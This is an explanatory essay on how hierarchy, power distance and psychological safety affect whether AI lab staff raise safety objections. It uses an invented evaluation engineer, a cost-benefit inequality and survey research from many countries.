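# How hierarchy and power distance shape whether AI lab staff voice safety concerns

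## What speaking up, silence and power distance mean in an AI lab

Employee voice means raising a problem or an idea with someone who has the power to act on it, when one could have kept quiet. Management researchers have studied voice and its counterpart, employee silence, for decades in workplaces from hospitals to factories. At companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), voice can affect public safety, because an employee may learn that a model is dangerous before anyone outside could, and the company's response depends partly on whether that employee tells someone who can act on it. The choice to speak may depend on hierarchy, the ranking of people by formal authority, and on power distance, the extent to which people accept and expect that power is unequal.

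In an invented example, an evaluation engineer at an AI lab tests models for dangerous abilities. On a Tuesday afternoon, she reruns a test of whether a model due to launch on Thursday can break into computer networks. Earlier models failed almost every task. This one completes a third of them when she gives it more time per task. The cause might be a fault in her set-up, and a proper check would take four days. She has four managers between her and the chief executive, who decides on launches: a team lead, the head of evaluations, a director of safety and a vice-president of research. She has spoken to the chief executive once, at a company lunch.

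She could enter the number in the results table and say no more. She could tell her team lead that the launch should wait, or write to the chief executive herself. She could also decide that the run was probably a fluke and go home.

### What a frontier lab does and what it decides

A frontier AI lab trains AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. Most are also businesses with products, customers and competitors, so everyone who works there can estimate what a delay would cost. Most of the safety risk comes from four kinds of decision.

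A lab first trains a model, which is a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation, often weeks or months long, that adjusts those numbers until the model does well at the tasks its developers set. Training can produce unplanned abilities and unwanted habits, so the decision to start a training run, or to let one continue after a worrying sign, matters before the model has any customers.

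Labs also use new models internally to write code or run experiments, and may do so before testing is finished. These models can have access to the company's own systems. For outside testing, the lab chooses which independent evaluators see the model, for how long and with how much access. An evaluator with three days and a restricted version can miss problems that longer testing would find. The last stage is release. A company can withdraw a model later only if it runs the model on its own servers rather than publishing it for anyone to download, and even then it cannot undo harm that has already happened.

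A safety objection is a staff member's claim that a model, test, launch or practice is too dangerous to go ahead as planned. If the engineer objects, her objection is to the release. But her result may matter just as much for internal use, since her colleagues may have been running the same model for weeks.

People outside the company see little of this. Customers and journalists see the released product and what the company publishes about it, and independent evaluators see the version they receive. A regulator may have the power to demand documents, but has to know which ones to ask for. On Tuesday evening, the evidence about this model is one log file and one engineer's interpretation of it. Unless she tells someone, safeguards that depend on the company knowing about the danger can't work.

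### Voice and silence

Morrison (2014), in the review *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns, problems or opinions to someone in a higher position. If the engineer complains only to the colleague at the next desk, she has not used voice in this sense. Morrison (2022), in a sequel with the same main title, excludes both talk that stays among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders, such as calling a newspaper.

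Speaking up, as defined here, is also voluntary. The engineer has to enter the test result in the table as part of her job, but she could choose not to tell a superior that the result is a reason to postpone the launch, and her silence could go unnoticed. A lab can therefore have a complete record of its test results even though nobody in authority has heard an objection.

Morrison limits voice to informal communication, which is too narrow for an AI lab. Companies also set up internal channels, which are formal routes for raising a concern outside one's own line of management. Using one is still voice in the ordinary sense, because the report reaches somebody who can act and the employee could have kept quiet.

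Silence means knowingly holding back a concern. Morrison distinguishes it from merely not speaking, because someone with nothing to report is not holding anything back. Suppose the engineer believes the danger may be real and says nothing, while one colleague never opened the test log and another read it but sincerely took the result for a glitch. Only the engineer is silent in this sense, but the chief executive can't tell the three apart because none of them reports anything. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) treats the withholding of information by people across an organisation as a collective phenomenon with causes in the organisation itself.

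A message can contain both voice and silence. The engineer might write to her team lead that "the network test came out a bit high, probably noise". She has reported the result but withheld her real opinion of it, which was the part relevant to the launch.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of voice by content. Liang, Farh and Farh (2012), in *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, call ideas for making an organisation work better "promotive" voice, and concerns about practices, incidents or behaviour that harm it "prohibitive" voice. Kakkar, Tangirala and colleagues (2016), in *The dispositional antecedents of promotive and prohibitive voice*, describe these as suggestions and warnings. The engineer is making a suggestion if she proposes that future tests allow more time per task, and giving a warning if she says that this model is too dangerous to launch on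 Thursday. A warning usually implies that somebody's work or judgement has fallen short. Hearing many suggestions from junior staff therefore tells a manager little about whether their warnings reach managers too.

This research fits AI safety imperfectly because both of those definitions concern harm to the organisation. A dangerous model may chiefly harm people outside the company, and launching it may be profitable for some time. In the sequel, Morrison identifies a related gap as the field's most significant blind spot. Researchers have tended to equate what is good for others with what is good for the employer, and their standard questionnaires do not cover reporting fraud or other misconduct. Scholars of industrial relations object more sharply that the field recognises only voice that serves management and overlooks unions and works councils. Morrison concedes part of the point. Results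 on everyday workplace suggestions therefore need some caution when applied to objections that would delay a launch.

### Exit and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from declines. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to repair the relationship (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people less likely to leave and so gives voice more time to work. Hirschman's idea of voice was broader than Morrison's and included public protest. An employee may leave instead of objecting inside the organisation, or after objecting. If the engineer resigns on Wednesday without explaining why, the launch proceeds and the company has lost the person who knew about the result. A credible threat to resign, however, may add weight to what she says. Loyalty can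 also keep her silent if she comes to think that a loyal colleague would not make trouble two days before a launch.

### Hierarchy, power distance and psychological safety

A hierarchy is steep if it has many layers or if the gaps in power between layers are large, and it can have one feature without the other. The engineer's company is steep by the first measure because there are four layers between her and the decision. A firm of thirty people with a single layer of management could be steep by the second if its founder alone sets pay, assigns projects and dismisses staff.

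Rank matters to a safety objection in two ways. First, it can bring stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, test or launch. In the example, only the chief executive is known to have this power, so an objection that ends with the director of safety has reached someone senior who still cannot stop the launch. Second, rank gives people the means to retaliate. Retaliation is any penalty for raising a concern, including dismissal and less obvious penalties that are much harder to prove, such as no longer inviting someone to meetings.

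Yi (2026), in *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension*, defines power distance as the degree to which people in a culture accept, tolerate and adapt to an unequal distribution of power. In the literature that Yi reviews, people at the high end regard authority as a fact of life and tend not to question a superior's orders, while people at the low end see ranks as an arrangement of convenience and expect a superior to consult them. The number of layers in a company does not determine which attitude prevails. Staff may defer to a founder in a company with hardly any layers, and a junior engineer may readily contradict a vice-president in a company with eight.

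*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a belief, shared by the members of a team, that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. Members who hold this belief are confident that the team will not "embarrass, reject, or punish someone for speaking up". They mostly take it for granted and seldom discuss it. Edmondson heard from two nurses on different teams in the same hospital about what happens after a drug error. One said "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while the other said "You get put on trial!"

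Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from similar concepts. A close-knit team may lack it, because closeness can make people less willing to disagree. Psychological safety doesn't require constant cheerfulness or low standards. It also differs from team efficacy, the shared belief that the team can turn new information into useful results. For example, an engineer may trust her colleagues not to punish her for speaking up but still doubt that it would achieve anything.

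Because the belief is shared within a team, it may not extend up the hierarchy. The evaluation engineer could be at ease with her team lead but afraid of the vice-president. Power distance could keep her quiet even when she expects no penalty, if she thinks people at her level shouldn't question a launch. A manager who promises that nobody will suffer for objecting addresses her fear but not that view.

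### Three levels of power distance

Researchers measure power distance in countries, organisations and individuals, often using the same term for all three. The psychologist Geert Hofstede popularised the idea by scoring whole countries. GLOBE, an international research programme on culture and leadership, also studies societies. Its questionnaires ask people how others in their society generally behave and, separately, how they should behave. The distinction is useful for power distance because a person can expect bosses to punish staff who contradict them and still think this is wrong.

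Within an organisation, power distance concerns what staff accept and expect from one another, for example whether a junior researcher may contradict a director in a meeting. The same attitude measured in one person is usually called power distance orientation. In *Individual power distance orientation and follower reactions to transformational leaders*, Kirkman, Chen and colleagues (2009) studied employees in China and the United States and treated this orientation as varying from one follower to the next.

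The wording of a survey question does not determine whether the results describe countries or organisations. Yi surveyed 1,238 members of organisations in Mexico, France, Great Britain and New Zealand, with ten questions on each of individual, family, organisational and societal behaviour. Yi then compared the answers by country, so even the answers about organisations describe France rather than any particular French company.

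A pattern at one level, such as countries, can disappear or reverse at another, such as individuals. In an invented example, three engineers in country A score 1, 2 and 3 for deference to rank and withhold 3, 2 and 1 concerns a year, respectively. Three engineers in country B score 4, 5 and 6 and withhold 6, 5 and 4. Both averages are 2 in country A and 5 in country B, so engineers in the more deferential country withhold more concerns on average. Yet within each country, the most deferential engineer withholds the fewest. Anyone who relied on the national averages to predict that the most deferential engineer in an office would withhold the most concerns would be wrong.

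Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to assume that patterns across countries also hold across individuals or organisations. *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* argues that work building on Hofstede and GLOBE makes this mistake. Both took answers from individuals, averaged them by country and analysed the averages. Answers that correlate across countries do not correlate in the same way across individuals or organisations, so a country scale cannot simply serve as a personality test. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, goes further and rejects as implausible the claim that national culture determines behaviour at levels below the nation.

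If the evaluation engineer grew up in a country with a high power distance score, the chief executive can infer very little from that score about what she will do on Tuesday evening. Her own power distance orientation would be more informative, and so would the lab's record of what happened to the last person who questioned a launch. A lab can't control where its staff grew up, but it can change how many people an objection must pass through, who has the authority to stop a launch, which internal channels exist and what happens to those who use them. The practical question is which of these structures suppress safety objections and which bring them to the surface. An objection doesn't have to prevail to be useful. The engineer's set-up may be faulty, and a chief executive who weighs her result and launches anyway has at least considered her evidence.

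## Finding out why a member of staff stays silent

The evaluation engineer might keep her result to herself because she expects a penalty for raising it, or because she expects the launch to go ahead whatever she says. Her employer needs to know which, since a promise of protection won't help someone who thinks objecting is pointless. Researchers have studied where these expectations come from and, to a lesser extent, whether they are accurate.

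### How a whole organisation falls silent

Morrison and Milliken built their 2000 model to explain why most people in an organisation, not only the timid ones, might withhold what they know. In the model, silence begins with senior managers, who, like most people, feel threatened by criticism and try to avoid it. Criticism from subordinates troubles them more than criticism from their own bosses. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the model, explains that managers tend to see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and more threatening to their credibility. Many managers also believe, usually without saying so, that employees mainly look after themselves, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy company.

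A manager with that fear and those beliefs has little reason to give staff ways to disagree. Senior managers take over decisions and do not survey staff or ask what they think of a plan. If somebody objects, the manager may assume that the person feels threatened by the change or has not understood it. A vice-president who thinks this way might see the engineer's result as a safety team's attempt to make itself look important.

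Employees work out together what their managers' behaviour means, and much of their information is second-hand. Suppose someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that the dissent was the reason, the story spreads, and staff come to believe that the company punishes critics, whether or not it does. Similarly, a few ignored suggestions can lead staff to believe that management ignores all suggestions. Such beliefs form most easily among people who resemble one another, stay in their jobs and depend on each other's work, because they talk to each other most. Pferner (2026), in *"Have you heard!?"*, also looks for the roots of organisational silence in narrative.

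Managers hear no objections and may assume that staff agree. Employees who feel shut out become less committed, which appears to confirm their managers' low opinion of them.

Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be more common in companies with many levels, because top managers there rarely deal with junior staff and so trust them less. They also expect more silence where the top team has worked together for a long time, where its members come from high power distance cultures, and where companies compete fiercely for shrinking resources. Frontier labs face fierce competition, but their resources often aren't shrinking. Morrison and Milliken based their theory on earlier research on feedback, diversity and group decisions, so it can guide an inquiry at a lab but can't replace one. According to the theory, staff may withhold warnings because they wrongly believe that speaking up is dangerous,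 a risk that a lab could easily miss.

### The reasons people give

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, whom they recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

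The subject people most often felt they couldn't raise was a colleague's or boss's competence or performance, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with how the organisation worked, or ideas for improving it, came next at 35%, and 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. The engineer's objection could involve all three, since it would also criticise whoever approved the test plan.

Respondents could give several reasons for their silence:

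| Reason | Share of the 40 respondents |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would suffer retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| It would upset, embarrass or harm someone else | 20% |

In addition, 32.5% cited their own inexperience or junior position, and 30% cited the organisation's structure or culture. One woman at a consulting firm said the rule for young staff was "don't speak unless you are spoken to".

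Staff fear more than dismissal. Milliken and colleagues propose that once coworkers see someone as a troublemaker, they trust her less and stop including her in discussions. She then finds it harder to get help with her projects, so her work and then her career suffer. A policy that forbids retaliation would cover dismissal but might not cover this decline, because no manager has to decide to punish her.

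Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it. This fits the idea that people learn silence from each other, although the interviewers could not check what the colleagues thought.

The 85% figure is the share of people who had kept quiet at least once in jobs they had held for four years on average. It does not measure what fraction of their concerns they withheld. The sample was small, young and made up of volunteers, and the interviewers asked specifically for memories of silence. Milliken and colleagues suspected that, if anything, the respondents under-reported their silence, because American MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up. Morrison and Milliken cite a larger *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers that also suggests silence is common. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors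 surveyed thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

Morrison, See and Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. According to NYU Stern, where two of them were professors, they found that feeling that they had little power relative to others at work was a key factor in why people stayed silent.

### Whether the fear is realistic

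Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, tested how managers react to challenging voice, which seeks to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which defends them. The Institute for Public Relations describes his three studies in *Upward Communication*. In the first, supervisors rated 281 restaurant managers, and more often rated the challengers as poor performers. This alone is weak evidence, because people who are doing badly may have more to complain about. In the second study, therefore, 45 students and working professionals played a manager and read material in which an employee either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less inclined to adopt the challenger's ideas. The third study, in which 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a small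 chain of bookshops, also linked challenging voice to lower ratings and less support for the person's ideas.

*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017) pooled many studies and found a similar split, in which people who make suggestions tend to have better job performance and people who give warnings tend to have worse. The correlation does not show why. Managers may mark down those who bring bad news, or people on troubled projects may have more to warn about.

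The engineer's objection would be both a challenge and a warning, so she has reason to expect that raising it would do her some harm, though this is not certain. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* describes conflicting earlier findings on whether speaking up helps or harms employees, and examines whether they are partly explained by disagreement between employees and their managers about how much the employee speaks up.

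Managers can also make speaking up easier. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in a restaurant chain and followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Staff who saw their general manager as open to input reported speaking up more, and psychological safety accounted for at least part of the connection. But openness and a related style of leadership explained only an extra 6% of the variation in voice in the first study, and 2% in the second, which controlled for how much people had spoken up before. The effect might be larger in jobs that are harder to leave, since a restaurant worker can take the same skills to "the store down the street". AI researchers can often change employers too, so it is unclear whether a lab should expect a larger effect. Detert and Burris also distinguish between announcing an open door and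 behaving in ways that explicitly welcome voice, and in their account the behaviour is what matters.

Staff may stay silent even when they have a good immediate boss. In *Speaking up to higher-ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) analysed interviews in which employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile. The employees referred to leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as to their own bosses.

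### Leaders who feel powerful

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, studied what happens in meetings. They put 106 students into 20 teams for a computer simulation of climbing Mount Everest, in which each member had different information, for example about weather or health. Half the team leaders first wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone. Teammates estimated that these leaders talked 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the other leaders. Their teams also rated them as less open and met 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

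In a second experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery that required them to pool their clues. When the member wearing a "LEADER" name tag had written about power, 25% of teams found the culprit, compared with 75% when the leader had written about grocery shopping. Writing about power made no significant difference without the name tag. Tost and colleagues conclude that power makes people more domineering, but that their teammates defer to them only when they have a formal title.

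In the last experiment, with 38 teams of four, some leaders were reminded in a note that every member had something unique to contribute. The note removed the effect of power on how much leaders talked. Leaders who felt powerful took up 28% of the discussion if they had read the note and 35% if they had not.

These results need more caution than their size suggests. The teams were few and temporary, and nobody in them risked a career. There are also concerns about the work Francesca Gino co-authored. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes these concerns as the background to a review by a group of her co-authors. Their project, Many Co-Authors, collects information on where the data for each of her joint papers came from but does not vet the answers. More recently, the Center for Creative Leadership (2025) examined audio recordings of 38 teams with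 nearly 200 participants and found that leaders spoke significantly more than their team members. This does not establish that a feeling of power was the cause, or that the teams made worse decisions as a result.

### The decision as an inequality

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to stay silent to an expected utility calculation, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by how likely it seems. In its simplest form, a person speaks when

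**p × V > q × L + e**

Here p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, and V is how much that change is worth to the person. On the other side, q is the chance of a penalty, L is how bad the penalty would be, and e is the effort of speaking. All five are the person's own estimates, so q is high if she believes the company would punish her, even if it never would.

The following numbers are invented, in arbitrary units. The engineer thinks that postponing the launch would be worth 80 if the danger is real and nothing if her set-up is faulty. She considers the two equally likely, so the expected value of postponing, V, is 40. She counts a serious penalty as a loss of 100 and the effort of writing up her objection as a loss of 2. In one version of her company, she expects a fair hearing but thinks that objecting would ruin her career. In the other, she expects a polite reply and no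 change to the launch date.

| | Fear keeps her silent | Futility keeps her silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the decision (p) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a penalty (q) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Expected gain (p × V) | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 |
| Expected cost (q × L + e) | 0.5 × 100 + 2 = 52 | 0.02 × 100 + 2 = 4 |
| If she were certain to succeed (p = 1) | 40 against 52: silent | 40 against 4: speaks |
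| If there were no penalty (q = 0) | 20 against 2: speaks | 0.8 against 2: silent |

In the first version, she stays silent even if guaranteed that the launch would wait, but she speaks once the chance of a penalty drops below 18%. In the second, ending retaliation altogether would not get her to speak, but she would if she thought she had more than a 10% chance of changing the decision. A lab that assumes every silent employee is afraid will therefore put effort into protections that some of its staff don't need.

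V measures what a postponement is worth to the engineer. If the model could cause great harm to strangers, V includes that harm only as far as she cares about it, while she bears the full penalty for speaking up. She may therefore stay silent even when speaking up would be better for the public.

### How layers weaken a message

The engineer's chance of changing the decision depends partly on whether the objection reaches the person who decides. If each of the four managers between the engineer and the chief executive passes a concern on with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. About three in four concerns would never reach the chief executive, even though each manager passes on most of the concerns they receive.

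If each manager passed on 70% of the concerns they heard, a concern would have a 49% chance of getting through two managers. If each passed on 90%, it would have about a 66% chance of getting through four. For half of all concerns to get through four managers, each would have to pass on about 84%.

Layers of management also affect whether she speaks at all. If the chief executive would postpone the launch half the time on hearing the objection, p is half of 24%, or 0.12. Her expected gain is 4.8, just above the expected loss of 4 in the futility example, so she speaks. With a fifth manager, the gain falls to about 3.4 and she stays silent. She could write to the chief executive directly, which would raise her chance of success to 0.5 and her expected gain to 20. But if going over four people's heads raised the chance of a penalty to 20%, her expected loss would be 22 and she would stay silent.

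The figure of 0.7 is invented, and real managers do not act independently. If they all fear the chief executive, a concern that would alarm one will probably alarm the next. Managers also soften messages instead of stopping them. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down bad news to their superiors. Some of that research suggests that people do this most when they want promotion and do not trust their boss, although the evidence is inconsistent. Every manager in the chain is somebody's subordinate and faces the same kind of choice as the engineer. "This model may be able to break into networks" could reach the top as "one test needs a second look". But a manager who understands the result may strengthen the objection by adding evidence and authority.

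### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality assumes that people weigh up whether to speak, but often they may not. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, to examine beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* presents the five they identified. Staff believe that criticising a practice will offend the boss presumed to support it, that they need solid data or a solution before speaking, that they should not go over the boss's head, that they should not embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms a career. Someone who has absorbed such a rule may feel no fear, only that speaking would be out of place. With the launch two days away, the engineer might think "I can't raise this until I've done the four-day check" and not notice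 that she has decided to stay silent until after the launch.

Detert and Edmondson trace these rules partly to early socialisation, which would explain why people can still hold them in a workplace where speaking up is safe. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* extends the idea to rules that teams and organisations come to share. The evidence that the rules affect behaviour is mixed. In *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, most of the rules predicted how much employees said they spoke up, but only the rule against embarrassing the boss predicted how much supervisors said employees did. People may also be more aware of their local taboos than this theory implies. *What You Still Can’t Say at Work*, a 2025 column in MIT Sloan Management Review, starts from the premise that most people know what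 they cannot say in their organisation, for example that staff do not trust key leaders.

Fear may also lead staff to overestimate the chance of a penalty for speaking up. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more readily remember events that justify their fear. Staff may also fear authority in general rather than any particular penalty, a possibility that *Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication* (Dai et al., 2022) connects with power distance.

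The inequality also has no separate term for loyalty, which can encourage voice or suppress it. A fifth of Milliken's respondents mentioned not wanting to upset or harm someone else. On average, though, loyalty seems to go with more voice. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that people who identify with their organisation speak up more. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris and colleagues, 2008), a study of 499 restaurant managers, found that voice was related to an intention to leave but not to emotional commitment to the company. Both results concern voice in general and may not hold for an objection just before a launch.

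People also wait for each other to speak. Suppose the chance of a penalty in the fear example drops to 10%, so the engineer compares a gain of 20 with a loss of 12 and would speak. Now suppose a colleague has read the same log. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will object, and that his objection would be as effective as hers, then hers adds something only half the time. Her expected gain falls to 10, so she stays silent. He may reason the same way, and then the chief executive hears from neither of them, although each would have spoken if the other had not read the log. If they talked first, they might object together, which could lower the risk for both.

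Finally, the inequality treats each choice about speaking up as separate, but the response to one objection changes what everyone expects from the next. *Speaking up, falling silent* (Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck, 2026) studies voice and silence as a toxic culture emerged in a technology company. The problem at a lab would probably develop in a similar way, rather than through a single decision.

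### Questions that separate fear, futility and loyalty

Milliken and colleagues asked people for a specific occasion when they had stayed silent, and then what they thought would have happened if they had spoken. A lab can do the same rather than ask "Why didn't you say anything?", which invites a justification. It can also ask whether the person would have spoken if there had been no penalty, and whether they would have spoken if success had been certain. These two questions correspond to the last rows of the worked example. The interviewer should not be in the person's line of management, since the person may have stayed silent out of fear of that manager.

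| Question | Fear | Futility | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have happened if you had raised it? | Something bad to me | Nothing | Something bad to a colleague or the team |
| Would you have raised it if nobody could trace it to you? | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Would you have raised it if you knew the launch would wait? | No | Yes | Probably not, if the delay would hurt the team |

Staff who stay silent out of fear need a lower risk of penalty, including informal penalties that start with being labelled. If they stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, the lab has to give objections a real chance of changing a decision and let staff see when they do. An employee who stays silent out of loyalty may still not speak up even if she is protected and has influence. She needs to hear from the people she is protecting that they would want to know about her concerns.

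Two further questions identify reasons for silence that the table doesn't cover. Asking "When did you decide not to raise it?" may reveal that the staff member never made a decision, in which case someone should ask her directly for her view before each launch. Asking "Who else knew, and did you expect them to say something?" identifies people who were waiting for each other to speak. In that case, one named person should be responsible for reporting the result.

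Some people will answer yes to both the tracing question and the launch question. They were probably already close to speaking up, and a modest change on either side of the inequality could be enough to make them do so.

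## Allowing for national culture

Research across dozens of countries justifies some allowance for national culture, but it does not justify guessing why a particular person kept quiet from where she grew up. Suppose the evaluation engineer grew up in Shanghai and works in San Francisco. A manager who knows a little about power distance might assume that she kept quiet out of deference, and never ask her. If she had grown up in Manchester, the same manager might look for another explanation.

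### How Hofstede and GLOBE measure power distance

Hofstede built his index from surveys that IBM ran among its own staff in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He combined three questions: how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, how their own boss makes decisions, and what kind of boss they would prefer. The formula is

**index = 135 − 25 × A + B − C**

A is the average answer to the question about fear, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). B is the percentage of staff who describe their boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and C is the percentage who would prefer a boss who consults them before deciding. In a hypothetical country where A is 3, B is 40 and C is 60, the index is 135 − 75 + 40 − 60 = 40, the same as the United States' score. If A were 2, meaning more frequent fear, the index would be 65, close to France's score. Because the index includes fear of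 disagreeing, the greater fear of disagreeing in high-scoring countries is not a separate finding.

The GLOBE Project surveyed over 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures. The table gives Hofstede's index and GLOBE's practice scores (how people behave, not how they should) for four countries that host leading AI labs. Higher numbers mean greater power distance.

| Country | Hofstede's index | GLOBE practice score (1 to 7) |
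|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 4.88 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 5.15 (England) |
| France | 68 | 5.28 |
| China | 80 | 5.04 |

On Hofstede's index, China is far above the United Kingdom. On GLOBE's, China falls between the United States and England, and all four countries lie within half a point of each other. A company that adjusted its management by country would treat its London and Beijing offices very differently if it used Hofstede's index, but almost identically if it used GLOBE's.

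Critics object that Hofstede's data came from a single company and are now half a century old. IBM's surveys did not cover mainland China, so China's score of 80 is a later estimate. Power distance also overlaps with other national differences. Among the workplaces in a 24-country study described below, the index correlated at about −0.6 with both national wealth and individualism, so an apparent effect of deference could partly reflect poverty or stronger ties to a group. GLOBE's weaknesses are that it surveyed middle managers rather than junior staff and asked them to describe a whole society, which may bring out shared stereotypes. McSweeney's objection to using a national score to explain behaviour within a country applies to both measures.

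### Whether inviting people to speak works everywhere

Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt (2005), in *Breaking the Silence Culture*, analysed a 1997 staff survey from one multinational company, with 136,018 respondents in 421 units across 24 countries. Because everyone had the same employer, differences between companies could not explain the results. The survey asked 21 questions on topics such as appraisals, local management and how the company's products compared with competitors'. Huang and colleagues used the share of "No Opinion" answers as a measure of silence. It averaged 14%, or about three of the 21 questions.

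They then looked at two ways of encouraging voice. One was formal involvement, or how much staff took part in organised activities such as quality meetings and team-building programmes. The other was a participative climate, in which staff believed they could challenge usual practice and talk openly to people above them without reprisal. The table shows how formal involvement related to silence. A more negative number means involvement went with a larger reduction in silence.

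| | Weak participative climate | Strong participative climate |
|---|---|---|
| Low power distance countries | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| High power distance countries | −0.10 (not statistically significant) | −0.29 |

In low power distance countries, formal schemes were linked to less silence even where the participative climate was weak. In high power distance countries, this was true only where staff also believed that managers wanted to hear from them. Huang and colleagues reason that staff there do not expect a say, so being asked for opinions in a meeting is unfamiliar, and it becomes confusing when managers seem uninterested in the answers. A participative climate was linked to less silence in both groups, with no significant difference in the strength of the link.

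National power distance mattered much less than what happened in each workplace. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in silence, a result that was only marginally significant, while formal involvement and climate together accounted for a further 16%. The company's averages for each country followed the power distance index only loosely. Belgium, Portugal and Turkey have almost the same scores, between 63 and 66, but staff chose "No Opinion" 21% of the time in Belgium and 7% in Portugal and Turkey. The figure was 15% in the United States and 10% in Thailand, which has a much higher power distance score.

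Some people who choose "No Opinion" really have none, and answering an anonymous question about appraisals is very different from objecting to a launch. The results are also correlations, so managers may have held more meetings where staff were already talkative. The results still give a lab a reason not to rely on a new internal channel alone, particularly at an office in a high power distance country.

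People also differ in how they react to having little say in decisions. *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) reports three studies in which it lowered commitment to the organisation more in the United States and Germany than in China, Mexico and Hong Kong. A fourth study, within a single culture, found a similar difference between individuals with different beliefs about power distance, in both their work attitudes and their job performance.

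These studies measured how people responded to being left out, not whether they had something to say. A manager who judges by a team's mood whether it has had enough say may therefore miss important information. Staff who never expected to be consulted about a launch may be content with the decision while holding a test result that nobody else has seen. In an American office, leaving people out is more likely to weaken their commitment to the lab, and perhaps lead them to quit.

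### Whether deference is a kind of fear

A person who defers to rank might keep quiet because they are afraid, think objecting is futile, or feel loyal to a boss. In *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, Knoll, Götz and colleagues asked 8,222 employees in 33 countries how often they had stayed silent for each of these reasons, and for selfish ones such as avoiding extra work. They collected the answers between 2014 and 2019 and compared them with GLOBE's practice scores, which were available for 22 of their 35 samples.

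Higher power distance was associated with more silence out of resignation and to protect others, but not significantly with silence out of fear or selfish motives. When Knoll and colleagues controlled for two other cultural dimensions, assertiveness and loyalty to one's own group, only the link with resignation remained significant. This suggests that a lab in a high power distance country should worry at least as much about staff who think objections are pointless as about staff who fear punishment. But there were only 22 samples, and in the combined analysis the estimate for fear (0.43) was almost as large as the one for protecting others (0.47), so a moderate effect on fear is still possible.

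The country averages did not fit the usual stereotypes. In the table, 1 means people never stayed silent for a given reason and 7 means they did so very frequently.

| Sample | Resignation | Fear | Protecting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.57 | 2.35 | 3.11 |
| Denmark | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.11 |
| France | 3.96 | 3.56 | 3.65 |
| Great Britain | 3.91 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Canada (English-speaking) | 4.04 | 3.85 | 3.86 |

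Chinese and Danish employees reported similarly low levels of silence, although Denmark scores 18 on Hofstede's power distance index and China scores 80. British and Canadian employees reported much higher levels. There was no American sample.

These findings do not establish that Chinese staff speak up more than British staff. All 264 Chinese respondents worked for one manufacturer in Shenzhen. The questionnaire also failed the strictest test of whether its averages are comparable across countries, so Knoll and colleagues used a statistical method that tolerates some differences in how people answer. They add that people from different cultures may define the same situation differently. For example, an employee who never thought of a problem as hers to raise may not remember having stayed silent about it.

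Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) did find a role for fear in four studies with 1,063 participants, reported in *Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication*. In the first study, among 246 Chinese adults, those more accepting of inequality reported worse communication with their superiors (a correlation of −0.32). The correlations for communication with colleagues and subordinates were weak and not statistically significant. The second study followed 211 people over three months. Those with a stronger belief in power distance were more afraid of authority six weeks later (a correlation of 0.56), and those who were more afraid reported worse communication with superiors six weeks after that (−0.34).

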